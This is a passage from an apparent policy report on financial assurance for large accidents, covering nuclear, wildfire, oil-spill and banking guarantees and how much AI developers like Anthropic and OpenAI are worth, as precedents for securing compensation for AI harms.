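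The limit may also weaken the incentive to take care, much as limited assets do in Shavell's model. Price-Anderson weakens it further by charging the owner that caused the accident the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner. But that owner would probably lose a valuable plant and have to clean it up. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal expenses. Owners also have some reason to watch one another, because each would have to pay for the others' mistakes.

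Supporters' best argument is that without the scheme, an owner with unlimited liability might go bankrupt long before it had paid $15 billion, so victims could be legally entitled to more money but receive less. But this is an argument for the pool, which Congress could in principle require without limiting liability. Germany, Japan and Switzerland all impose unlimited liability on reactor operators, though they require much less cover (€2.5 billion, ¥120 billion and €1.2 billion respectively). Japan's rule did not fully protect its taxpayers, as the government still had to provide financial help after Fukushima.

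It is uncertain whether US companies would build reactors on those terms. The draft report relies on statements by power companies and their suppliers that they probably would not, but these companies benefit from the limit. Some operators accept unlimited liability under Japanese and Swiss rules, perhaps because they expect the government to help after a disaster.

### California's wildfire fund

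California created its Wildfire Fund in 2019, after fires linked to Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) equipment drove the company into bankruptcy. According to the California Earthquake Authority, which runs it, the fund insures the state's three large investor-owned electric utilities. It pays when claims against a utility over a fire its equipment caused exceed $1 billion.

The fund was designed to pay about $21 billion. InsuranceNewsNet's *After ever-costlier California fires, new study could shape state's response to era* reports that utility shareholders and electricity customers were each to provide half. Not all of the money was paid in at the start. Meeting papers from the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, show assets of $14.4 billion on 31 March 2026. In the first three months of 2026, the fund received $213 million from a charge on electricity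 bills and $103 million in investment income.

The fund's $14.4 billion is posted security, and it is the largest amount for accidents in this comparison. The California Wildfire Fund (2025) warned in its annual report that claims from the Eaton Fire, which began near Los Angeles in January 2025 in Southern California Edison's service area, might exhaust the fund if the company is liable. The fund's recorded liabilities in March 2026 included only $273 million of expected payments to PG&E for two earlier fires, so the $14.4 billion is a poor guide to what will be left. Price-Anderson premiums, by contrast, apply separately to each accident, so a second accident would create a new obligation to pay.

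Compensation has taken time even though the money was available. Southern California Edison opened a voluntary compensation programme in October 2025, nine months after the fire. By 21 April 2026 it had received 3,200 claims and made offers worth $475 million, but had paid only about $95 million to 735 claimants. The fund has since agreed to advance money to the company so it can settle claims sooner.

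In September 2025 the state closed the original fund to new fires and created a second account of up to $18 billion for fires that started after 19 September. Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026) reports that the money will come from customer charges and utility contributions, and that the law allows up to $10 billion in bonds. In August 2026, the administrators were still planning when to start raising the money. Most of the new account is therefore callable rather than already collected, even though it extends a scheme known for collecting money in advance.

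The California Earthquake Authority estimated that a fund would need about $36 billion, twice the new account's capacity, to have a 75% chance of staying solvent for 20 years.

### Pools for ships, oil spills and nuclear accidents abroad

Shipowners pool their liabilities through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. The clubs in the International Group, which insure most of the world's ocean-going ships by tonnage, share claims above $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance for the largest claims. They cover oil pollution up to $1 billion per incident. As mutual insurers, they can ask their members for more money after heavy losses.

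If a tanker spill costs more than the shipowner has to pay, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds can provide more money in member countries. The 1992 Fund brings total compensation to 203 million special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on several major currencies. A supplementary fund, which fewer countries have joined, raises this to SDR 750 million, or around $1 billion. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the funds, which collect most of the money for a major spill after it happens.

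Governments also help one another pay for nuclear accidents, but with much smaller sums. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists two international funds paid for by member states, one of SDR 117.9 million and another, under a separate treaty, of €300 million. The NRC expects the first fund to add about $57 million after a US accident.

| Pool | Most it could pay for one event | Posted beforehand | Callable |
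|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson, large US reactors | $16.3 billion with surcharge | None | All, from insurers and reactor owners |
| California, fires up to 19 September 2025 | Whatever remains in the fund | $14.4 billion in March 2026 | Further charges and contributions |
| California, later fires | Up to $18 billion | Little or none by August 2026 | Customer charges, utility contributions and bonds |
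| Shipowners' clubs, oil pollution | $1 billion | Clubs' general reserves | Most, from clubs and reinsurers |
| Oil spill funds | About $1 billion, including the shipowner's share | Small working balances | Most, from companies that receive oil |
| International nuclear funds | SDR 117.9 million or €300 million | None | All, from governments |

Like the decommissioning trusts, the pools above $10 billion all rely on businesses with captive or dependable customers. A pool of companies without such customers would depend more on its members' own finances. If an accident cut revenue across the industry, members could struggle to pay the premiums just as they came due.

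## What did companies pay after disasters they had not secured in advance?

BP has recorded about $66 billion in costs for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, more than 400 times the maximum security that US rules could have required beforehand. It has paid mainly from profits and by selling assets. Two electricity companies could not cover their costs that way. PG&E went bankrupt after wildfires in California, and a trust has paid the victims about 71% of the compensation it awarded them. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a state-backed body provided nearly all the money that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) needed for compensation.

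### What US rules required of BP

The Deepwater Horizon was a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. It exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, and oil leaked from the well for almost three months.

US law required offshore operators to show that they could pay for a spill. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-679, Part 3*, the record of a hearing after the Deepwater Horizon accident, gives a standard requirement of $35 million and a maximum of $150 million. The amount depends on the largest spill the operator might cause, and the top band in the offshore regulator BOEM's *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes* starts at 105,000 barrels. A US court later put the Deepwater Horizon spill at about 3.2 million barrels, about 30 times that threshold, but a well that could cause a spill that size needed no more cover than one that could leak 106,000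 barrels.

The Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Disaster* explains that the law made operators pay all the costs of removing the oil but capped what they owed for economic losses and damage to natural resources at $75 million. A federal fund, financed mostly by taxes on oil, could pay up to $1 billion more per incident.

BP's costs had reached $65.8 billion by the end of 2017. The maximum required assurance of $150 million was 0.23% of that, and the standard $35 million was 0.05%. Even the maximum would have left more than $65 billion unsecured.

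The rules have changed little since. A rule in the Federal Register (2014) raised the $75 million cap to $133.65 million from January 2015, to adjust for inflation since 1990. The new cap is about 0.2% of BP's costs. According to its 2017 annual report, BP still generally bought insurance only where a law or contract required it.

### The $20 billion trust

Eight weeks after the explosion, BP's leaders met President Obama and agreed to create a $20 billion fund for claims. BP also agreed not to rely on the liability cap, according to Claims Journal's *How New Independent BP Claims Process Should Work* (2010).

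BP planned to pay $20 billion into its oil spill compensation fund in stages. Its press release, which appears in Talking Points Memo's *About the Fund* (2010), sets out payments of $3 billion in the third quarter of 2010, $2 billion in the fourth, and $1.25 billion a quarter after that, which would complete the total at the end of 2013. Until then, BP would set aside US assets worth $20 billion as security. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to establish $20 billion oil spill compensation fund* reports that BP intended to reduce these assets as it paid in cash.

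On this schedule, the trust would have received $5 billion by the end of 2010, and the other $15 billion would still have been a promise backed by BP's assets. BP paid into the trust after the disaster, but the money the trustees held served as posted security for claims that BP had not yet settled.

The trust gave victims some independence from BP. Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, decided the claims, and a three-judge panel heard appeals. BP told the US securities regulator that it had no role in decisions to pay individuals and businesses. Claimants who disliked a decision could go to court or apply to the federal fund, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Claims and Escrow*. Feinberg did not handle claims by federal and state governments, and any leftover money would return to BP, according to the company's statement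 in eNews Park Forest.

BP cancelled three quarterly dividends to save cash. It resumed them in early 2011 at 7 cents a share, which the NZ Herald describes as about half the old level. BP had about 18.8 billion shares, so the cancelled dividends would have cost roughly $8 billion, more than the $5 billion due to the trust in 2010.

### How large the trust was compared with BP

BP's New York shares, each representing six ordinary shares, fell from about $60 on the day of the explosion to about $27 in late June. This reduced BP's market value from about $190 billion to about $85 billion.

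| | Share of market value before the spill | Share of market value at the low point |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion trust | 11% | 24% |
| $65.8 billion total cost | 35% | 77% |

BP's market value fell by about $105 billion, much more than the spill eventually cost the company. In June 2010, investors did not know when the leak would stop or how much BP would owe, and they may also have feared that it would lose its US business. A company's valuation may therefore fall furthest while the size of its liability is still unknown.

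### From $41 billion to $66 billion

BP took seven years to reach a fairly stable figure for its costs.

| Date | BP's total cost so far, before tax |
|---|---|
| End of 2010 | About $41 billion |
| End of 2012 | $42.2 billion |
| July 2016 | $61.6 billion |
| End of 2017 | $65.8 billion |

In July 2016 BP (2016) announced that it could now reliably estimate all its remaining material liabilities. The total rose by another $4.2 billion in the next 18 months, partly because businesses' claims for lost income cost more than BP had expected.

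Much of the increase after 2012 came from a settlement with the federal government and the five Gulf states. The Justice Department announced the final terms in October 2015, and a court approved them in April 2016. The settlement was worth up to $20.8 billion, slightly more than the trust.

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Penalty under the Clean Water Act | $5.5 billion |
| Damage to natural resources, including $1 billion BP had already promised | $8.1 billion |
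| Natural damage discovered later | Up to $0.7 billion |
| Economic claims by the five states | $4.9 billion |
| Economic claims by local governments | Up to $1.0 billion |
| Other claims | $0.6 billion |

BP is paying most of this in yearly instalments, some over as long as 18 years. Separately, it recorded a $3.85 billion charge in 2012 for an agreement to settle all federal criminal charges.

BP's latest annual results (BP, 2026) are consistent with a total slightly above $65.8 billion. Excluding interest, BP added only $51 million in new spill costs in 2024 and $31 million in 2025. At the end of 2025, more than 15 years after the accident, it still had $7.3 billion of spill liabilities, about 11% of the total.

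BP paid $1.1 billion towards the spill in 2025, but the recorded liability fell by only $0.7 billion. Most of the difference probably arose because BP records future instalments at their present value, which grows as the due dates approach. BP will therefore eventually pay more than the $7.3 billion it still records as a liability.

Lower tax payments covered part of the cost that BP's shareholders would otherwise have borne. BP had recorded a cost of $61.6 billion by July 2016, or $44.0 billion after tax. The difference of $17.6 billion is 29% of the pre-tax cost and nearly as much as the trust.

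### PG&E paid victims partly in its own shares

PG&E's equipment caused or contributed to several fires in California between 2015 and 2018. The worst was the Camp Fire of November 2018, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later. California set up its Wildfire Fund too late to compensate the victims of these fires.

Under its bankruptcy plan, PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion for wildfire losses. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that governments and insurance companies received their share entirely in cash. Individual victims were to receive $13.5 billion through a Fire Victim Trust, half of it in PG&E stock.

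The trust received about 477 million shares, which had to trade at about $14 to be worth half of $13.5 billion. United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires PG&E again vows to do better* puts the price at around $10 in mid-2021, so the shares were worth about $2 billion less than planned. Each dollar of the share price was worth about $7,000 to the average eligible claimant. Victims had in effect become investors in the company that had harmed them, so another large fire could have reduced their compensation.

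The trustees waited for the price to recover and sold the last shares in December 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments* reports that the sales brought the trust's total to more than $14 billion, enough to meet the original target. But that target was too low to pay all the claims. The Fire Victim Trust (2026) had awarded $19.57 billion by 31 October 2026 and paid $13.96 billion. The shortfall is $5.6 billion, an average of about $84,000 per eligible claimant. The trust has said it will make no further general distributions.

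The payments also took years. The trust at first paid only part of each award because it did not know how much its shares would sell for or how many claims it would approve.

| Date of increase | Share of each approved award paid |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | 30% |
| February 2022 | 45% |
| January 2023 | 60% |
| April 2024 | 66% |
| October 2024 | 70% |
| October 2026 | 71.25% |

The trust for PG&E wildfire victims had at an early stage sent money to only about a tenth of them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Payments To PG&E Wildfire Victims Up To $141M, But Process Moving Slow*. Most of that money went to people in particular need, in preliminary payments of up to $25,000. By the end of April 2022 the trust had distributed about $3.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Victims of the Camp Fire waited almost eight years for their last payment, and victims of the 2015 Butte Fire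 waited eleven.

The last increase came from a settlement with a tree-trimming company, one of several businesses the trust had pursued over the fires. Under the bankruptcy plan, PG&E had given the trust its rights to sue these businesses. Such rights can add to what victims receive, but the money may arrive very late.

The trustee, Cathy Yanni, said of victims who had expected full payment, "In bankruptcy, no one gets 100%." Paying in shares made more money available than PG&E could probably have raised in cash in 2020, but it gave the riskiest form of payment to the people least able to wait.

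### The Japanese state paid for Fukushima

In March 2011, three reactors at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down after an earthquake and tsunami. TEPCO's liability was unlimited under Japanese law, but the cover arranged in advance was a tiny fraction of the damage. TEPCO received ¥188.9 billion under a government indemnity contract, which covers nuclear accidents caused by natural disasters that private insurers exclude.

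By August 2026, TEPCO had also received ¥11.55 trillion in grants (TEPCO, 2026) from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, which the government set up after the accident. The indemnity supplied only 1.6% of the combined money. At the April 2026 exchange rate, the grants come to about $72 billion and the indemnity to $1.2 billion. The dollar value was higher when TEPCO paid most of the compensation, because the yen was much stronger.

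The corporation gives TEPCO money in small amounts. TEPCO asks for more whenever compensation is about to exceed what it has received so far. The August 2026 request was its 172nd, about one a month since the accident.

The government provides these grants first, and nuclear operators, including TEPCO, repay much of the money through yearly contributions. Electricity customers therefore bear part of the cost, including customers of companies that had nothing to do with the accident. In 2012 the government also put ¥1 trillion of new capital into TEPCO and took majority control.

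TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) lists ¥11.55 trillion in compensation paid by April 2025. About ¥7.4 trillion was for businesses and other organisations, a figure that seems to include decontamination work. Individuals received about ¥4 trillion, including ¥0.45 trillion for people who had left their homes voluntarily.

TEPCO now expects compensation to reach ¥13.67 trillion, according to Japan IR's *Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings, Incorporated* (2026), a summary of TEPCO's latest business plan. The whole accident will cost more, because TEPCO must also remove the melted fuel and dismantle the reactors. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total at ¥23.4 trillion.

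TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion just before the accident. Even if victims could have collected all of that as well as the indemnity, about ¥10 trillion of the expected compensation would still have been unpaid. In practice they would have received far less, because the share price collapsed and TEPCO's bondholders had a priority claim on its assets.

TEPCO made provisional payments to some victims early on. State support kept the money from running out, but claims were still coming due 15 years after the accident.

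### Why the outcomes differed

The cost of each disaster relative to the size of the company explains much of the difference. The market values below are rough, and the costs are not fully comparable. For example, BP's figure includes cleanup and penalties, while TEPCO's excludes most of the work on the damaged reactors.

| | BP | PG&E | TEPCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $65.8 billion | More than $25 billion | ¥13.67 trillion |
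| Market value before the disaster | About $190 billion | About $35 billion | About ¥3.4 trillion |
| Cost as a share of market value | 35% | About 70% | About 400% |
| Main source of money | Profits and asset sales | Cash and new shares | State-backed grants |
| Not yet paid | $7.3 billion, due in instalments | $5.6 billion of individual awards, which the trust will not pay | About ¥1.9 trillion of expected compensation |

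Three cases are too few to show how large a loss a company can survive, and they leave out companies that abandoned their sites, like the owner of the Delaware chemical plant. But they suggest that a company can be judgment-proof against a loss well below its former market value, as PG&E was.

BP also had assets that other companies wanted to buy. When it agreed to the trust, it planned to raise $10 billion from sales, according to Mail & Guardian's *BP agrees to $20bn oil-spill fund* (2010). It later raised the target to $38 billion and, according to Rappler, had met it by early 2013, a year ahead of schedule. The sales equaled 90% of its spill costs at that point but also reduced its oil production. TEPCO's latest plan, by contrast, aims to sell about ¥200 billion of assets, 1.5% of its expected compensation bill. An electricity company needs most of its power stations and lines to keep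 operating, so it cannot sell them as easily as BP could sell individual oil fields.

BP kept earning money after the spill. Excluding spill costs and other unusual items, it earned $20.5 billion in 2010, about four times what it owed the trust that year. But TEPCO lost the damaged reactors and then had to shut down its others, so its income fell just as claims arrived.

Instalments made BP's costs much easier to pay. In 2025 its profit for shareholders was only $55 million, but its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and similar items were $37.6 billion. The year's settlement payment was 3% of that. Higher oil prices have since made the payments easier still. BP earned $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Morningstar's *BP Slashes Net Debt as Earnings Soar* (2026). BP might have struggled if it had owed the full $65.8 billion in June 2010, when its market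 value was $85 billion and the asset sales had barely begun. Its record therefore shows what a large company can pay over 15 years, which may be much more than it could pay in the first year.

The effect of political pressure is harder to judge. BP agreed to commit $20 billion before any court had ruled on its liability. It might have used the liability cap to resist many claims, but it would probably have owed the money anyway, because the cap does not protect a company that broke federal safety rules or was grossly negligent, as a court found BP had been in 2014. White House pressure mainly made BP commit the money years earlier, which mattered a great deal to fishermen and hotel owners who had lost a season's income. The government also had unusual leverage, because BP needed its permission to keep drilling in US waters.

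This kind of pressure works only on a company that has the money to pay. Neither PG&E nor TEPCO did, and both supplied electricity to millions of people, so neither government could simply let them close. California let a bankruptcy court reduce what PG&E paid and helped protect utilities against the cost of future fires. Japan supported TEPCO so it could keep paying compensation. Customers in both places kept their electricity, but PG&E's victims lost more than a quarter of what the trust had awarded them.

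## Does the financial system hold larger guarantees?

Finance has much larger guarantees than the nuclear industry. In June 2026, clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts, held about $2.4 trillion of collateral, 25 times the balance of all US decommissioning trusts. One Chinese bank can absorb losses of about $900 billion before its depositors lose anything. But this money protects trading partners, depositors and other creditors. Very little of it would compensate outsiders injured by a firm. The largest arrangements for compensating outsiders are still the nuclear and wildfire pools, at $14 billion to $18 billion.

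### Clearing houses

A futures contract or interest rate swap may run for years, and either side could fail before it ends. A clearing house deals with this risk by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It then has to protect itself against the failure of its members.

Members whose positions have lost value pay the clearing house, usually every day, and it passes the money to those whose positions have gained. These payments, called variation margin, stop unpaid losses from building up. Members also post initial margin, which is meant to cover any further loss while the clearing house closes a failed member's positions, and they pay into a shared default fund.

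Suppose a member fails and closing its positions costs $100 million. If the member had posted $70 million of initial margin and put $10 million into the default fund, the clearing house would use that $80 million first. It would typically then add some of its own capital, say $5 million, and take the last $15 million from the other members' contributions. Members of Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden lost about €107 million this way in 2018, when one electricity trader defaulted.

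CCP Global's *PQD Quarterly Trends Report* (2026) adds up the collateral at 63 clearing houses at the end of June 2026.

| | Required | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Initial margin | $1,692 billion | $2,121 billion |
| Default funds | $219 billion | $248 billion |
| Total | $1,911 billion | $2,369 billion |

All of this is posted security, which the clearing house can sell without suing anyone. It values the collateral below the market price in case prices fall. Government bonds make up 44% of the initial margin, cash 29% and shares 19%. The weakest part is probably the 6% in unsecured deposits at commercial banks, which might fail in the same crisis as a member.

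However, the full $2.4 trillion is not available for any single event. A member's initial margin covers only its own default, and each default fund serves only one clearing house. The default funds average $3.9 billion, although the largest are much bigger. Risk.net's *CCP default funds grew to record size ahead of Iran war* reports $107.2 billion at 24 clearing houses at the end of 2025, including the clearing houses' own capital, or an average of $4.5 billion each. Both averages are much less than the $16.3 billion that US reactor owners and their insurers could have to pay after one accident.

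A margin system would be hard to set up for AI accidents. Market prices show each day how much a member has lost, and a clearing house can usually close a position within days. It can also check its margin requirements against actual price movements. CCP Global reports that initial margin was sufficient in 99.85% of such comparisons on average. No one has similar data on AI accidents, and a developer cannot limit the harm by closing a position. Posting margin also costs members less than the amount posted, because they can use bonds and shares they would own anyway and get them back when the position closes.

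### The largest banks

Regulators require about 30 of the world's most important banks to be able to absorb a very large loss without public money. This total loss-absorbing capacity consists mainly of shareholders' equity and long-term debt that regulators can write off or convert into shares if the bank fails.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, funded by $80 billion of deposits, $10 billion of this debt and $10 billion of equity. If $6 billion of the loans go bad, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the bank carries on with $4 billion of equity. If $15 billion go bad, the shareholders lose everything and the debt holders lose $5 billion. Regulators can turn the remaining $5 billion of debt into shares, which gives the bank new owners and some capital. Depositors lose money only if losses exceed $20 billion.

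The largest single-firm figure in this comparison is the loss-absorbing capacity of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). ICBC's *Pillar 3 Disclosure Report of Capital Management* (2026) gives it as 6,395 billion yuan on 30 June 2026, or about $900 billion at the September 2025 exchange rate implied by Risk.net's *ICBC’s equity fund RWAs surged fivefold in Q3*.

| Part of ICBC's capacity | Billion yuan |
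|---|---|
| Common equity, mostly past profits the bank has kept | 3,941 |
| Preference shares and perpetual bonds | 365 |
| Lower-ranking debt and surplus loan-loss reserves | 1,233 |
| Other loss-absorbing debt | 110 |
| Outside commitments to recapitalise the bank if it fails | 746 |

ICBC's outside commitments, about $105 billion, probably reflect a regulatory allowance rather than a sum that anyone has set aside, because they equal exactly 2.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk). If they were callable cover, as they appear to be, they would exceed all the US decommissioning trusts. Without them, ICBC would still have about $795 billion.

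JPMorgan Chase's *Pillar 3 Regulatory Capital Disclosures* (2026) gives the equivalent figure for the largest US bank, which had $590.5 billion on the same date, including $250.3 billion of long-term debt. That was $100 billion more than the required $490.5 billion, which is about five times the balance of the US decommissioning trusts.

This capacity belongs in a broad ranking of assurances but not in a strict one. It is not posted security, because equity and debt only record who supplied the bank's money, and the bank has since lent or invested most of it. No trustee holds it, and it shrinks whenever the bank's assets lose value. Nor is it callable cover, since the investors have already paid. It most resembles the minimum asset requirement in Shavell's model, because it gives the owners more to lose. It also provides more assurance than a mine operator's self-bond, because outside investors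 have put in money and agreed to lose it before depositors do.

A bank's capital can pay for some harm to outsiders. Courts can order a bank, like any other company, to pay damages from its assets, and regulators require banks to hold capital for "operational risk", which includes fraud, system failures and lawsuits. At JPMorgan Chase, operational risk accounts for $460 billion of the $2,124 billion in risk-weighted assets under one of the two methods the bank must use. With a total capital requirement of 15%, the bank must hold about $69 billion in capital for operational risk.

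This capital requirement may be the best precedent in finance for making one company hold resources against its own mistakes, and the amount is larger than EDF's decommissioning fund. However, the same capital also has to cover bad loans. It increases the bank assets that injured outsiders could reach, but they have no special claim on it.

Banks also have an incentive to restore their capital before they fail. If a bank's capital falls below its requirements, including the buffers above the minimum, regulators restrict its dividends and some bonuses. A company that relies on a parent guarantee or passes a financial test may face no similar pressure until it fails the test.

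### Deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, insures up to $250,000 of each customer's deposits at each bank. When a bank fails, the agency usually sells it to a healthier one or pays the insured depositors directly. It then recovers what it can from the failed bank's assets, and its Deposit Insurance Fund bears the rest of the loss.

The fund held $153.9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the FDIC. In the last quarter, it collected $3.0 billion in charges from banks, earned $1.2 billion in interest and spent $0.6 billion on running costs. No insured bank failed in that quarter.

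The fund's balance was 1.42% of insured deposits, which implies about $10.8 trillion in insured deposits. The FDIC (2026) announced in August that the ratio had risen to 1.48% by June 2026. If insured deposits had not changed, the fund would then have held about $160 billion.

The fund's legal minimum reserve ratio is 1.35%. RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025) puts the agency's 2026 target at 2%, which would have required about $217 billion at the end of 2025. In June 2026 the agency nevertheless proposed charging banks less, citing the fund's financial health (Sanneh, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*, 2026). The fund is above its minimum and growing, but the proposal shows that political support for building up a fund can weaken after a few quiet years.

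The FDIC's Deposit Insurance Fund is posted security, because banks have paid the money to a public agency and cannot take it back. The money is pooled, so the whole balance is available for one bank's failure. The fund is less than a third of the loss-absorbing capacity required of JPMorgan Chase alone, which is partly why regulators make the largest banks carry their own. If the fund runs short, the FDIC can charge banks more and borrow from the US Treasury. After two large banks failed in March 2023, it used a special charge on other banks, much like a retrospective premium, to recover the cost of protecting deposits above the insured limit.

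The fund protects members of the public only as bank depositors. A family that lost its home because of a bank's negligence could not claim on the fund for that loss.

Insured banks can easily afford the charges. They earned $90.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and the $3.0 billion in charges is about 3% of that. Replacing the whole fund would take less than two quarters of the industry's profit. Frontier AI developers could build a similar fund this way only if they had steady profits from which to pay the charges.

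### Appeal bonds

A company that loses a lawsuit in a US court can usually appeal, but unless it posts a bond, the winner may start seizing its assets during the appeal. The bond covers the judgment and often interest and costs. The surety that issues the bond might have to pay the whole amount within a few years, so it will usually want collateral for a very large bond.

In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes and set the appeal bond at $12 billion. Philip Morris said it could not post that much and might have to file for bankruptcy. The company had an obvious interest in a lower bond, but many state governments also supported one because they were relying on yearly payments that Philip Morris owed them under a 1998 settlement with tobacco companies. The next payment was due within weeks.

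The judge then accepted much weaker security. Philip Morris placed in escrow a $6 billion note from its own parent company, which would have been worth little if tobacco lawsuits had bankrupted the whole group. It also agreed to deposit $800 million in cash over about a year, less than 7% of the original bond. Together, the note and this cash came to $6.8 billion. The note also paid 7% interest, which added another $420 million a year to the deposits.

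An appeals court restored the larger bond, but the Illinois Supreme Court allowed the smaller one and, in December 2005, overturned the $10.1 billion judgment. The larger bond could therefore have bankrupted Philip Morris over a debt it turned out not to owe.

In 1985 a Texas jury found that the oil company Texaco owed a competitor, Pennzoil, $10.5 billion for interfering with a takeover, and state law required a bond for the full amount. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, days after the US Supreme Court lifted an order that had protected it from having to post the bond. It later settled for $3 billion.

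After a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, Exxon posted a $6.75 billion letter of credit to secure the full award while it appealed. The Supreme Court eventually reduced the damages to about $0.5 billion.

More than 40 states now limit appeal bonds, often to between $25 million and $150 million, though some of the limits apply only to tobacco companies that signed the 1998 settlement. Legislators wanted to stop a single trial court from bankrupting a company before anyone had reviewed its decision, and to protect the states' own tobacco income. But the limits leave the largest judgments with the least security relative to their size. A $150 million bond would have covered 1.5% of the Illinois judgment, and for almost three years the plaintiffs would have borne the risk of the defendant going bankrupt. Many of these laws reduce that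 risk by letting a court demand a larger bond if the company starts moving its assets out of reach.

California, where several leading AI developers are based, caps appeal bonds only for the tobacco companies. Other defendants generally need a surety bond for one and a half times the judgment. A developer facing a $20 billion judgment in a California state court might therefore need a $30 billion bond, more than four times the size of Exxon's letter of credit.

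Appeal bonds secure a debt that an appeal court might confirm, so they count as assurance in the broad sense. But a company posts one only after the harm and the verdict, and an insolvent company cannot get one.

### The largest assurances under two definitions

The broad ranking below includes any obligation for which a company or its investors arranged money before payment was due. The narrow ranking includes only arrangements that were made before any harm occurred and were meant to compensate people outside the industry. The table lists only the leading examples of each kind, so it omits other large banks that would otherwise take several of the top places.

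Nuclear decommissioning trusts are too small to lead the broad ranking, and they do not qualify for the narrow one because they pay for dismantling reactors. BP's oil spill trust does not qualify either, because BP created it after the spill.

California's newer wildfire account ranks first in the narrow ranking, but the Price-Anderson pool is arguably the stronger precedent because its full amount is available again for each accident. None of the arrangements in that ranking depends on a single company.

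| Arrangement | Amount | Who provides it | Broad rank | Narrow rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral at 63 clearing houses | $2,369 billion | Their members | 1 | – |
| ICBC's loss-absorbing capacity | About $900 billion | One bank's investors and outside commitments | 2 | – |
| US Deposit Insurance Fund | $153.9 billion | Insured banks | 3 | – |
| US nuclear decommissioning trusts | $95.5 billion | Reactor owners, each for its own plants | 4 | – |
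| EDF's dedicated assets | About $53 billion | One company | 5 | – |
| BP's oil spill trust | $20 billion | One company | 6 | – |
| California's account for later wildfires | Up to $18 billion | Three utilities and their customers | 7 | 1 |
| Price-Anderson pool | $16.3 billion per accident | Insurers and owners of 95 reactors | 8 | 2 |
| California's original wildfire fund | $14.4 billion | Three utilities and their customers | 9 | 3 |
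| Exxon's letter of credit | $6.75 billion | Banks, for one company | 10 | – |
| Shipowners' oil pollution cover | $1 billion per spill | Mutual insurers and reinsurers | 11 | 4 |

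## What are frontier AI developers worth, and how much cash do they have?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth about $2.2 trillion in early December 2026. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at $1.25 trillion a month earlier. Anthropic probably has about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly half of it from its stock market listing in November. But it has committed $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing capacity, and will owe much of that even if it doesn't use the capacity. OpenAI does not publish its cash balance.

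### Valuations from 2024 to December 2026

A private company's valuation usually comes from its latest funding round. If investors pay $10 billion for 1% of the shares, the whole company is valued at $1 trillion, although nobody has offered that much for it.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $157 billion (October) | About $18 billion (early in the year) |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $61.5 billion |
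| Autumn 2025 | $500 billion (October) | $183 billion (September) |
| Early 2026 | $852 billion (March) | $380 billion (February) |
| May 2026 | – | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $1,250 billion | $1,500 billion, at the listing price |
| 4 December 2026 | – | About $2,200 billion |

OpenAI's latest reported valuation, $1.25 trillion, comes from unnamed sources. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a Bloomberg report that investors sent the company $11 billion on 6 November and might add up to $9 billion more. The full $20 billion would buy about 1.6% of OpenAI at that valuation, so the figure depends on what a few investors will pay for a small stake.

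Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its IPO, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). In late October, Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) had given an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, while one shareholder had reportedly suggested aiming for about $1 trillion.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November. Thomas Terrats noted in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that they fell below $83 within a week. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) reported that they were about 45% above that price by 4 December. Anthropic's valuation therefore rose by about $0.7 trillion in two weeks, but the company received none of that money.

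The other developers are part of larger companies. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* cites a Reuters report that SpaceX was seeking a $1.75 trillion valuation in a listing planned for June 2026. Alphabet, which owns Google, was worth about $2.3 trillion at the end of 2024 and $3.8 trillion a year later. Meta's value rose from about $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion over the same year.

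Much of these groups' value comes from other businesses, which helps them pay claims. Google, for example, could still sell advertising if it had to withdraw its AI models. But a parent company is not normally liable for a subsidiary's debts, so people with a claim against xAI might not be able to collect from the rest of SpaceX.

### How much cash Anthropic has

Reports of Anthropic's cash range from $122 billion to $146.6 billion, mainly because they use different dates. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its listing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, but the accounts in it end on 30 June. On that date the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, the figure Tully reports.

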